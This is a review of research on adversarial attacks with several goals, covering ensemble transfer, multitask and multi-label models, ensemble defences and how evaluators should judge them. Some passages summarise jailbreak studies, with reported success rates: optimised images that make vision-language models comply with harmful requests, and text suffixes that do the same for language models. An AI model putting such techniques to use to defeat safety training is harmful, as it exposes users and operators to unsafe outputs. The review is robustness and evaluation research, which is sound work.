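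A better search can matter more than a larger ensemble. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks that used the same three CLIP surrogates and tested them on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Average success was 36.2% for one earlier method and 77.1% for theirs. Their method uses several late layers of each surrogate instead of only the last one. It also penalises differences between surrogates, which helps keep the attack from neglecting one of them, much as min-max weighting does.

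### Images for several vision-language models

Success on the surrogates is a poor predictor of transfer when the goal is to change how a model behaves. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make models comply with harmful requests. For each of three ensembles of eight models, a single image succeeded on all eight, even on requests not used to make it, but failed on every model outside the ensemble.

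These results are some of the strongest evidence against a general decline in success on the attacked models. Attacking eight models reached the same final loss as attacking one, in about as many steps, although each step requires more computation. The equal loss is more informative than the equal success rate, because a success rate near its maximum can hide a drop in performance that would show in the loss.

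Attacks did transfer between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues took nine versions of one model that differed only in details of their training. They attacked one, two or eight versions at a time and tested the result on another version, the target. Success on the target rose with the number of versions attacked and was close to the maximum with eight. The exception was a version trained in two stages instead of one, to which no attack transferred. For the smaller ensembles, they chose the versions most similar to the target, so the rise with ensemble size is unlikely to be due to greater similarity.

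Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) report separate success rates for attacked and held-out models in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*. They optimised images for either one model or an ensemble of three out of four models, and had another model judge whether the replies were unsafe. The table shows results for the version of the attack that aimed for a range of replies. Its third column averages each model's rate over the three ensembles that included it.

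| Model | No attack | Image for this model | Image for this model and two others | Image for the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 1.9% | 93.4% | 63.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.9% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4% | 72.9% | 35.7% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 87.3% | 73.8% | 32.2% |

Using one image to attack three models lowered the average success rate on those models from 80% to 60%. On held-out models, the rate stayed close to what it was without an attack, except on LLaVA. Rahmatullaev and colleagues describe LLaVA's safety training as comparatively weak, and the model gave unsafe replies fairly often even without an attack. Their claim that the attack transfers across models therefore rests mainly on one model that was already easy to mislead.

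When the attack aimed for a single fixed reply, average success on the attacked models rose instead, from 40% for one-model images to 61% for three-model images. As in the UniAda tests, the single-goal searches must have missed better perturbations. The measure of success may also have contributed, because the search rewarded the fixed reply while the judge looked for unsafe content. An image that fits one model very closely could produce the fixed reply without producing unsafe content.

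Adversarial images appear to transfer better when they change what a model recognizes than when they change how it behaves. Using 12 CLIP encoders as surrogates, Liu and colleagues got GPT-4o to mention the target object in 52% to 99% of its descriptions with a budget of 16/255, depending on the object, and in 22% to 58% with a budget of 8/255. Their surrogates and measures of success differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues, so we can't attribute the contrast to the goal alone. However, a goal such as "make this look like a cat" does give separately trained models an obvious direction in common.

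### A different label for each model

Shared directions are much less useful when each model must output its own label. Khan and colleagues tested this case on the nearly identical digit classifiers described earlier. They chose a random wrong label for each attacked network and required the others to keep the correct one. One of their two search methods found a perturbation for every non-empty subset of four networks. They also made all five of their networks output several chosen combinations of labels.

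These attacks are possible because even nearly identical networks respond differently to some changes. In the linear model, these differences come from the parts of the gradients peculiar to each network, which hinder transfer but let an attacker steer each network separately. The digit results therefore show that one perturbation can meet several goals that don't share a direction. The searches did not find the smallest perturbations, however, so the results do not establish that the extra goals could be met without a larger perturbation.

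Khan and colleagues also checked a fifth network that was not part of the attack. When they fooled more of the four networks in the attack into answering "9", the fifth became less confident in the correct answer, "0", even though the average perturbation was smaller. Perturbation size therefore does not explain the stronger transfer. A more likely reason is that fewer networks had to stay correct. Requiring a network to stay correct makes the search less likely to use changes that affect all the networks, which are the changes most likely to transfer.

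A test with fewer networks fits this account less well. A third network's average confidence in the correct label was 0.778 after an attack that fooled one network and protected another, compared with 0.843 after an ordinary attack on one network. Protecting a network therefore seemed to increase transfer, but the two attacks used different versions of the search, and each average covers only 25 images. Average confidence also doesn't show how often the attack succeeded, since 0.778 could mean that it fooled the third network on about a fifth of the images, or that it lowered the network's confidence a little on all of them and fooled it on none.

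## Are models with several tasks or labels harder to attack?

A multitask model produces several kinds of output from one input. Given a street photograph, it might label every pixel by type of object (segmentation), estimate how far away each surface is (depth), and redraw the photograph (reconstruction). Shared layers, called the backbone, turn the photograph into features. A separate decoder network for each task then turns those features into that task's output.

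An attacker can use one perturbation to cause errors in every task or in only one. A joint attack usually harms each task less than a dedicated attack would, because a single perturbation of limited size has to affect all of them. Researchers disagree about whether training a model on extra tasks also protects it when the attacker targets only one.

### A theorem about the average loss

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, define a model's vulnerability as the largest change in loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over the data. For a small L2 budget, this is approximately the budget times the length of the loss gradient. In a joint attack on M tasks, they take the loss to be the average of the M task losses, so the joint gradient is the average of the task gradients g₁ to g_M. Their theorem says that vulnerability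 is proportional to

√( (1 + (2/M) × S) / M ),

where S adds up, over all pairs of tasks, the covariance of the two gradients divided by the variance of one. If every pair has the same correlation r, the expression becomes √((1 + (M − 1)r)/M), which is the inverse of the cost factor in the linear model.

The uncorrelated case follows from expanding the squared length of a sum, as in the linear model. If the gradients are uncorrelated and average zero over the data, the cross terms average zero, which leaves M squared lengths. If each squared length averages σ², dividing their sum by M² gives σ²/M. The joint gradient therefore has a typical length of σ/√M, so a model with four tasks is half as vulnerable as a model with one.

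The derivation assumes that all the task gradients follow the same distribution, so no task typically has longer gradients than another. It also depends on averaging the losses rather than summing them. With four perpendicular gradients of equal length, the joint attack raises each loss by half as much as a dedicated attack would, so the average damage is halved but the total across the four tasks is doubled. The theorem does not cover attacks on a single task.

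### A case with an exact answer

In linear regression with several outputs, the best attack can be calculated exactly, without the small-budget approximation. Choi and Alfeld, in *Theoretical Bounds on the Adversarial Robustness of Reduced-Rank Regression*, give the example of a model that predicts three companies' profits from sales data. The model multiplies the input x by a matrix A, so a perturbation δ shifts the predictions by Aδ whatever the input is. The best perturbation with an L2 budget of c points in the direction that A stretches most, and the length of the shift is c times the largest singular value of A, the factor by which A stretches that direction.

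If K outputs have weight vectors of length 1 and each pair has the same correlation r ≥ 0, the largest singular value is √(1 + (K − 1)r), so the total squared shift is c²(1 + (K − 1)r). Dividing by K gives the average squared shift per output, which matches the square of the expression from Mao and colleagues. At r = 0.5, going from one output to ten raises the total from c² to 5.5c² and lowers the average to 0.55c². Adding outputs never reduces the total, because the old perturbation still shifts the old outputs by the same amount. Whether a model with more outputs is harder to attack therefore depends on whether one measures total or average damage.

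Choi and Alfeld focus on models that tie the outputs together by limiting the rank of A, the number of independent directions it uses. They prove that this limit leaves robustness unchanged when every output counts equally and the attacker has an L2 budget. Their proof treats the limited model as a truncated version of the full model that keeps the largest singular value. This treatment is exact if the input features are uncorrelated and vary equally. Otherwise, the limit can reduce the worst damage but not increase it. When some outputs count more than others, they prove only upper and lower bounds on the change.

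### The experiments behind the theorem

Mao and colleagues first treated each output pixel of a segmentation model as a separate task. Using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, they attacked random subsets of the pixels. As the subsets grew, the joint gradient got shorter and the model's accuracy under attack rose. The gains slowed once the subsets included many neighbouring pixels, whose gradients are correlated.

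They then trained models on several tasks and attacked all of the tasks together. On Cityscapes, a model trained only on depth had an error of 6.81 under attack, compared with 5.81 for a model trained on depth, segmentation and reconstruction. Segmentation, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, improved less, from 15.75% to 16.36%. These comparisons favour the multitask model, because the attack on it had to divide its budget among three tasks, while the attack on the single-task model could spend it all on one.

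Attacks on one task at a time remove that advantage. With an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), adding reconstruction to a Cityscapes segmentation model raised its overlap under attack from 10.15% to 11.22%. Adding segmentation to a depth model cut its error from 10.8 to 9.69. Both segmentation models had an overlap of about 49% on clean images, so the gain in segmentation is small compared with the damage that remains.

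The broadest test used Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes labeled for many tasks. Mao and colleagues paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the 10 others as an auxiliary task and attacked only the main task. Adding the auxiliary task improved the main task's performance under attack in 90 of the 110 pairs, and the average improvement over all pairs was 10.23%. The effect varied widely. Adding one form of depth estimation improved segmentation by 44.6%, while adding reshading, which predicts how a scene looks under new lighting, made another form of depth estimation 17.1% worse.

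### The reply

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on Taskonomy with 935 models covering different combinations of tasks. Their standard attack was 25 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, twice the budget in the 110-pair test. They measured the relative increase in a task's error, so a value of 2 means the attack tripled the error.

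They confirmed the earlier finding for L2 attacks. Extra tasks did not reliably help under L∞ attacks, at budgets above 4/255, or with larger backbones. With the two larger ResNet backbones, 80% of the multitask models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than the corresponding single-task models.

Their results also show how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker adds a second goal. The table compares attacks on the same two-task models, trained with equal weights.

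| Task measured | Model's other task | Error increase, this task attacked | Error increase, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Segmentation | 5.74 | 1.99 |
| Surface normals | Segmentation | 7.43 | 4.61 |
| Segmentation | Depth | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Depth | Another form of depth | 5.28 | 5.42 |

When the attack also targeted segmentation, the damage to depth fell by about two-thirds, while the damage to segmentation was almost as great as before. Segmentation evidently dominated the joint gradient. A single perturbation could target two forms of depth estimation without becoming less effective against either, as one would expect when the goals are nearly the same.

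This dominance explains why adding a task to a joint attack can increase vulnerability. Ghamizi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the increase. With equal weights, the limit depends on the lengths of the new task's gradient and the longest existing one, not on the number of tasks. Because the joint gradient is an average, adding a task with gradient g to N tasks with joint gradient R changes the joint gradient to (N × R + g)/(N + 1). This can be longer than R only if g is longer than R. For example, two perpendicular gradients of length 1 have a joint gradient of length 0.71. Adding a third perpendicular gradient of length 5 raises this to 1.73.

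The theorem of Mao and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that all gradients follow the same distribution. They found an exception when they added depth estimation, which lengthened the joint gradient, and they attributed this to the large range of depth values. When Ghamizi and colleagues attacked a growing number of tasks in a five-task model, vulnerability often rose, mostly when they added segmentation to the attack. Part of this comes from how each loss is scaled, because multiplying one task's loss by ten also makes its gradient ten times as long.

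### What stronger attacks did to the gain

Ghamizi and colleagues next changed how much each task counted during training, using weights that earlier work had tuned for accuracy on clean images. The main task was now less vulnerable to PGD in every pair. They then tried two attacks that adapt as they run. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size and momentum, and their own attack, WGD, adjusts the weights on the tasks.

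The next table shows for how many of the 20 task pairs the main task was less vulnerable than in a model trained on that task alone. The counts come from comparing the published error increases.

| Attack | Equal training weights | Tuned training weights |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| WGD | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Auto-PGD | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Tuning the weights made the models harder for PGD to attack but not more robust. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which effective perturbations still exist but the model's gradients don't lead the search to them. For depth paired with segmentation, tuning cut the error increase under PGD from 5.74 to 1.25, but under Auto-PGD the increase was 18.27 with tuned weights and 17.17 with equal ones.

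Equal weights gave mixed results even under PGD. Single-task models were more vulnerable than multitask ones on two of the five tasks in Ghamizi and colleagues' figures, although they write that single-task models were no more vulnerable. Every auxiliary task made surface normals and occlusion edges (the outlines where one object hides another) less vulnerable to PGD. Under Auto-PGD, this benefit disappeared for occlusion edges but persisted for surface normals, where adding segmentation cut the error increase from 19.02 to 12.99.

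Small differences in these results mean little. The error increase for the model trained only on occlusion edges was 81.77 in one set of Auto-PGD results and 68.06 in the other, even though tuning should not matter for a model with only one task.

The choice of auxiliary task therefore matters more than the number of tasks. To avoid testing every combination on a large model, Ghamizi and colleagues suggest using a small one as a guide. The correlation between vulnerability on a ResNet-18 backbone and on a ResNet-50 was 0.94.

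The reply does not directly refute the 110-pair result. Mao and colleagues gave the auxiliary task a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, so the tuned models are probably a closer match to theirs than the equally weighted ones. The tuned models are the ones whose gains largely disappeared under Auto-PGD, which Mao and colleagues did not use. But Ghamizi and colleagues did not run Auto-PGD on the original models, and some of the original Cityscapes gains remained under Houdini, an attack that directly targets the overlap score.

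Mao and colleagues have good evidence that a joint attack harms dissimilar tasks less on average, and Ghamizi and colleagues have good evidence that extra training tasks do not reliably protect any one task. Auxiliary tasks may still help as part of a stronger defence. *GAT* (2023) combines them with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. On chest X-rays, it raised the area under the curve during attacks from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 83%. This gain came from the combination, so it does not show that adding tasks is enough.

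### Harming one task and sparing the others

An attacker may want to disrupt one task while the others keep working, for example so that a fault in one output doesn't draw attention to the rest. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks*, require the perturbation to raise the loss on one task without raising it on any other. Their search uses a weighted sum of the task losses, with negative weights for the spared tasks, and adjusts the weights automatically at each step.

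Without this requirement, attacking one task also damaged others. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, an attack on segmentation alone nearly doubled the depth error, from 40.57 to 78.36. With the requirement, the depth error was 39.56, slightly lower than before the attack. The tasks the attack spares can improve because the search for a perturbation uses the correct answers for every task, which an attacker outside a laboratory would often lack.

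The table shows how much less the attacks damaged their target task when they also had to spare the other tasks, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Attacks lower the overlap scores and raise the errors.

| Task attacked | Clean images | Others ignored | Others spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, segmentation overlap | 46.56% | 10.11% | 12.32% |
| NYUv2, depth error | 40.57 | 240.52 | 225.11 |
| NYUv2, surface normal error | 23.41 | 68.05 | 63.29 |
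| Cityscapes, segmentation overlap | 54.20% | 11.31% | 10.02% |
| Cityscapes, part segmentation overlap | 51.82% | 14.65% | 12.22% |
| Cityscapes, disparity error | 81.51 | 824.75 | 1,008.44 |

Sparing the other tasks made the attack slightly weaker on NYUv2 but stronger on Cityscapes. The simpler search, which ignored the other tasks, must therefore have missed better perturbations on Cityscapes, as in the UniAda tests. Under L2 budgets, the simpler search did better on Cityscapes too, with a disparity error of 1,611.60 against 1,026.31 at the larger of the two budgets tested. Sparing tasks thus sometimes weakened the attack less than using a poor search did.

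In a linear model, the effect of adding a second goal can be calculated exactly. *Does Knowing More Make You Easier to Trick?* (Choi, 2025) proposes studying a regression with two outputs in which the attacker must change one without changing the other. The geometry is the same as for fooling one linear classifier without changing a second one's score. If the two outputs' weights have a correlation of 0.9, the attacker can achieve only 44% of the shift possible without the second goal. On NYUv2, extra goals weakened attacks only slightly, which suggests that the attacker had plenty of directions that affected one task and not the others, even though networks with shared layers might be expected to have highly correlated tasks.

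### Removing several labels from an image

A multi-label classifier decides separately whether each label applies, so one photograph can be labelled "person", "road" and "vehicle". An attacker can choose any set of labels to change, and the number of possible sets doubles with each added label. With 100 labels there are about 10³⁰ sets, far too many to compute a perturbation for each.

In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (CVPR 2025), Mahmood and Elhamifar compute one universal perturbation per label and add them together as needed. To attack "person" and "road", the attacker adds those two perturbations and trims the sum to the size limit. Perturbations made separately do not combine well, so Mahmood and Elhamifar train them to work in combination. At each training step, their better method takes one label's perturbation and adds a random mixture of the others.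 It then adjusts the perturbations so that the chosen label still changes and labels whose perturbations are not in the sum stay the same. It also keeps the perturbations perpendicular to one another.

The experiments tested sets of up to 20 labels on OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded, which appears to be a joint success rate. The "dedicated" perturbations were computed for each set of labels.

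| Labels in the set | Dedicated | Separate patterns, summed | Separate patterns, weighted sum | Patterns trained to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 97.9% | 29.6% | 49.4% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 6.3% | 22.8% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 0.4% | 13.4% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 96.3% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% |

The summed patterns' success rate fell sharply because of how the attacker built the perturbation, not because the goals were incompatible, since dedicated perturbations met the same goals within the same budget. Choosing the best weights for the sum helped only a little. When Mahmood and Elhamifar mapped the combinations of two separately trained patterns, they found no prominent region where both labels changed. Whether the patterns were perpendicular doesn't explain the difference, since the separately trained patterns were also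 almost perpendicular.

The flat rates for dedicated perturbations are surprising too. If each label changed independently 97.6% of the time, all 20 would change on only 62% of images. One likely reason the rates stayed flat is that an image counts only if it contains every label in the set, so the labels in a large set must often appear together. The budget of 0.05 was also large. On another dataset, NUS-WIDE, a dedicated perturbation for one label succeeded 98.9% of the time at 0.05 but only 63.5% at 0.01. With a smaller budget, success might have fallen as the number of labels grew.

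Success did decline as the number of labels rose when the perturbations had to work on a different classifier. On the COCO photographs, dedicated perturbations transferred to a second classifier 34.6% of the time for one label, 10.6% for three and 5.4% for five.

The success rates also don't account for changes to other labels. With 20 target labels on OpenImages, the combined patterns changed 1.67% of the non-target labels on successfully attacked images. If that percentage covers the other 80 labels in the test, it amounts to about 1.3 unwanted changes per image. A stricter penalty on such changes reduces the attack's success. For single labels on NUS-WIDE, it cut unwanted changes from 6.17% to 4.40% of labels and lowered the success of dedicated perturbations from 98.9% to 93.1%.

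### Asking for fewer labels to change more

Some attackers want to change as many labels as possible, no matter which. Van Thiel found in *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget* that targeting every label is a poor way to do this when the perturbation budget is small. In one example with 80 labels, the attack wasted part of its budget on 14 labels whose confidence ended up between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of the threshold for a change.

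For example, suppose a linear model has two labels whose scores have perpendicular gradients of length 1. Each score must change by 0.08 to flip its label, and the L2 budget is 0.1. An attack aimed equally at both labels changes each score by about 0.071 and flips neither, but an attack aimed at one label can change its score by 0.1, which is enough to flip it.

Van Thiel therefore attacked only a subset of labels on each image, favouring those whose confidence was already close to the threshold. Across two types of classifier and three datasets, this changed up to 131% more labels than targeting every label. The attack worked best when it targeted about five labels for every three that changed, partly because confidence is an imperfect guide to how easily a label changes. Van Thiel also tried favouring labels that tend to change together, but this gave little or no further improvement.

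## How should a defender or evaluator read a falling success rate?

If attacks fail more often when they have more goals, a defender could try to add goals deliberately, for example by having several models vote, filming a scene from several angles, or changing each input at random before classifying it. Such defences have often appeared much more robust in early tests. In several cases, a better attack with the same budget then removed much of the gain, so the first attack had failed mainly because its search was weak.

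### How many goals a defence imposes

The number of goals an attacker must meet depends on how a defence combines its models' outputs. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for object detectors in self-driving cars, runs several versions of a detector and can keep any object that at least one version reports. An attacker must then fool every version to hide a stop sign, but only one to make the car detect a sign that isn't there.

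An attack on stop signs succeeded 19.5% of the time when the detector versions differed in both weights and behaviour, 61.3% when they differed only in weights, and 49.8% when they differed only in behaviour. Varying both also gave the lowest detection accuracy, with a mean average precision of 0.424, compared with 0.544 for weights alone and 0.476 for behaviour alone. This is probably because more varied detectors make more varied mistakes, and the rule keeps every false detection. Using more than ten versions improved robustness little.

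Many ensembles average their members' scores, so an attacker does not have to fool every member. Suppose an ensemble has three linear models with perpendicular gradients, one of length 10 and two of length 1. Each model changes its output when its score falls by 1, and the ensemble changes its output when the average falls by 1. Fooling all three models takes an L2 perturbation of about 1.42. But a perturbation of 0.3 along the longest gradient lowers that model's score by 3 and the average by 1, which fools the ensemble even though the other two models are still right.

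### Why diverse gradients should raise the cost

In the linear model, fooling K ensemble members whose gradients are perpendicular and equal in length takes √K times the L2 perturbation needed to fool one, as with any K perpendicular goals. The same factor applies if the attacker only has to shift the members' average score. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) therefore trained members to have misaligned gradients, which made the ensemble more robust to attacks transferred from other models.

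*TRS* (2021) shows that attacks can transfer between two models even when the models' gradients are perpendicular. The two decision boundaries can run very close together while zigzagging in different patterns. The gradients are then perpendicular almost everywhere, yet a perturbation that crosses one boundary usually crosses the other. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found strong transfer between models with almost uncorrelated gradients. *TRS* proves that transfer is low if the gradients are perpendicular and the models are smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the image changes.

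An ensemble can also seem more robust than it is when its members have diverse gradients, because these partly cancel when an attack adds them up. *MORA* (2022) presents an attack that instead reweights the members, and finds that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences to varying degrees.

In a plain average of the ensemble members' gradients, one member's gradient can outweigh the rest, which *TREND* (2020) calls "gradient domination". Perdomo and Singer point out that when an attack targets the ensemble's combined output, members it has already fooled keep influencing the search. An attack can also fool the combined output without fooling every member, so an evaluator should state which counts as success.

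### Many labels against ten networks

Fort tested whether ensembles resist a single perturbation designed to give each of many images its own target label. Each ensemble averaged the scores of some or all of ten small networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each ensemble size, Fort ran three 500-step searches for one perturbation that would give 128 images their target labels. Fewer images reached their targets as the ensemble grew.

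Adding networks in this test made each goal harder to reach but did not add goals, because each image still needed only one label from the ensemble. The result shows that the search relabelled fewer images in 500 steps when the ensemble was larger. It does not show that larger ensembles need a larger perturbation than some budget allows, because the perturbation had no size limit. Running each search until the number of relabelled images stopped rising would help show whether the larger ensembles had a lower capacity or only took longer to attack.

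### Several cameras and sensors

In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023) attacked two detectors that locate pedestrians by combining seven camera views of a courtyard. MVDET combines the views with convolutional layers, and MVDeTr adds a transformer. The table shows each detector's recall, the share of people it found. The last figure is calculated from the reported fall of 46.09%.

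| Patch | MVDET | MVDeTr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| Existing patch, made for one view | 82.6% | 92.9% |
| Existing natural-looking patch, made for one view | 65.3% | 92.6% |
| Patch made for MVDET | 27.1% | 93.3% |
| Patch made for MVDeTr | not reported | about 50% |

An evaluator who tried only the existing patches would have concluded that MVDeTr was almost immune. To attack MVDET, Tarchoun and colleagues calculated the loss gradient in every view and averaged the gradients wherever the patch appeared. The resulting patch had no effect on MVDeTr. They then added a second loss that disrupts the transformer's attention, the mechanism that links features across views, and combined the two losses with PCGrad.

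The 62% success rate reported for the second attack is the relative fall in MODA, a score that counts both missed people and false detections. It is not a joint success rate over the seven cameras. About a quarter of the fall came from extra false detections, so the 62% figure overstates how many people the patch hid.

The existing patches damaged MVDET more when they appeared in more views. Extra cameras therefore give the attacker more places to influence the detector as well as more views to overcome. In these tests the patches appeared in all seven views, which would be hard to arrange in a real courtyard.

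Adding a second kind of sensor may not give the attacker another goal. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, disturbing one sensor at a time. Disturbing the camera severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates, even though the radar data was intact. Disturbing the radar did less damage, especially to object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the systems' heavy reliance on the camera. Their camera attacks were blurs and lens distortions that needed no access to the model, so an optimised perturbation might do more damage.

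### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combine several of these ideas in one defence. They give a single network copies of each image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour, and attach a small classifier to each of many layers inside it. When they attacked the final layer, most earlier layers still recognised the original object, so an attacker should have to fool many layers at once.

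CrossMax, the rule for combining the layers, is meant to keep one overconfident layer from deciding the result. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, from each label's scores, it subtracts the highest score any layer gives that label. Finally, it ranks the labels by one of their lower scores, such as the third highest across layers, so a label needs support from several layers to rank well.

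Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. Without any training on attacked images, a combination of three such networks still classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images correctly at a budget of 8/255. Adding that training raised the results to about 78% and 51%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the released code and attacked it again. The table shows the share of 100 test images that the defence still classified correctly, averaged over ten runs. From the fourth row onwards, each row adds a change to the attack in the row above.

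| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average gradients over random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defence and the budget were the same for every attack, so the fall from 61.8% to 11.3% came entirely from a better search. The largest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the search, then applying the resulting perturbations to the full defence. CrossMax had masked the gradients without removing the perturbations that fool the network. The final figures are still upper limits on robustness, because another attack might succeed on more images.

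The first version of this re-evaluation had the opposite problem. It reported that the defence had almost no robustness, but its attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that perturbations could therefore reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the table gives their corrected results. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

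The 13.8% is for the released version of the defence. In preliminary tests with the correct budget, Fort measured over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version. Fort also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images and a short list of labels, and most people chose the attacker's label. Two images are little evidence, but they suggest that a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what people see too. When it does, the model's answer is not clearly an error.

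### Attackers who avoid the extra goals

A low joint success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can use several inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated how many text suffixes it takes to make each of eight language models comply with a harmful request. They searched for a suffix that worked on as many models as possible, removed those models, and repeated the process on the rest. This took 5.4 suffixes on average, 4.1 after all eight models had trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6.

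Even when no single suffix defeats every model in a pool, a set of fewer suffixes than models can be enough to defeat them all, and shared training can lower the number needed. The measured number is an upper limit, since a better search might need fewer suffixes. A weak search would therefore make a pool look more robust by this measure too.

Other defences rely on the attacker not knowing which models to fool. *What's in the box?!* (2021) proposes training models to have different weaknesses and deploying one at random. In a test with four such models, any model left out of the attack stayed fairly accurate. When the attack included all four, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, so the extra goals offered little protection once the attacker had all the models.

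### Hard goals or a weak search?

An evaluator can test an attack on a problem that is known to have a solution. Zhang and colleagues did this by retraining a network's final layer so that every input has a nearby input with a different label. The attack from the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found such an input only 60% of the time, which showed that the attack was too weak before anyone had built a better one.

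To test whether a search can meet several goals at once, an evaluator could take a perturbation within the budget that changes many outputs, record those outputs, and set them as targets for a new search. One perturbation already produces them all, so if the search fails, its low joint success on other targets is poor evidence that those targets are incompatible. Passing is weaker evidence about the search, since the recorded targets may be unusually easy to combine.

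Standard attacks are a useful start, but *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that Carlini and colleagues' checklist also calls for attacks adapted to the defence. AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of "Ensemble everything everywhere", even with automatic convergence checks.

A sound report of an attack with several goals states:

- the joint and average success rates, and the rate for each goal, as *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* does for ensembles;
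- the budget, and a check of the final perturbed inputs against the originals;
- the number of steps and restarts, and whether more of them still raise success at the highest goal count;
- how the evaluator chose the goals, including how many combinations they tried and whether the results are for the best one or the average;
- the weights on the goals and how the search set them, since min-max weighting alone raised joint success from 48% to 90% in one of Wang and colleagues' tests;
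- single-goal baselines with the same budget and a search strong enough that no multi-goal perturbation beats them, as happened in the UniAda tests;
- whether the attacker knew about the defence and adapted the attack to it. In the dispute over multitask models, much of the apparent robustness disappeared under a stronger attack.
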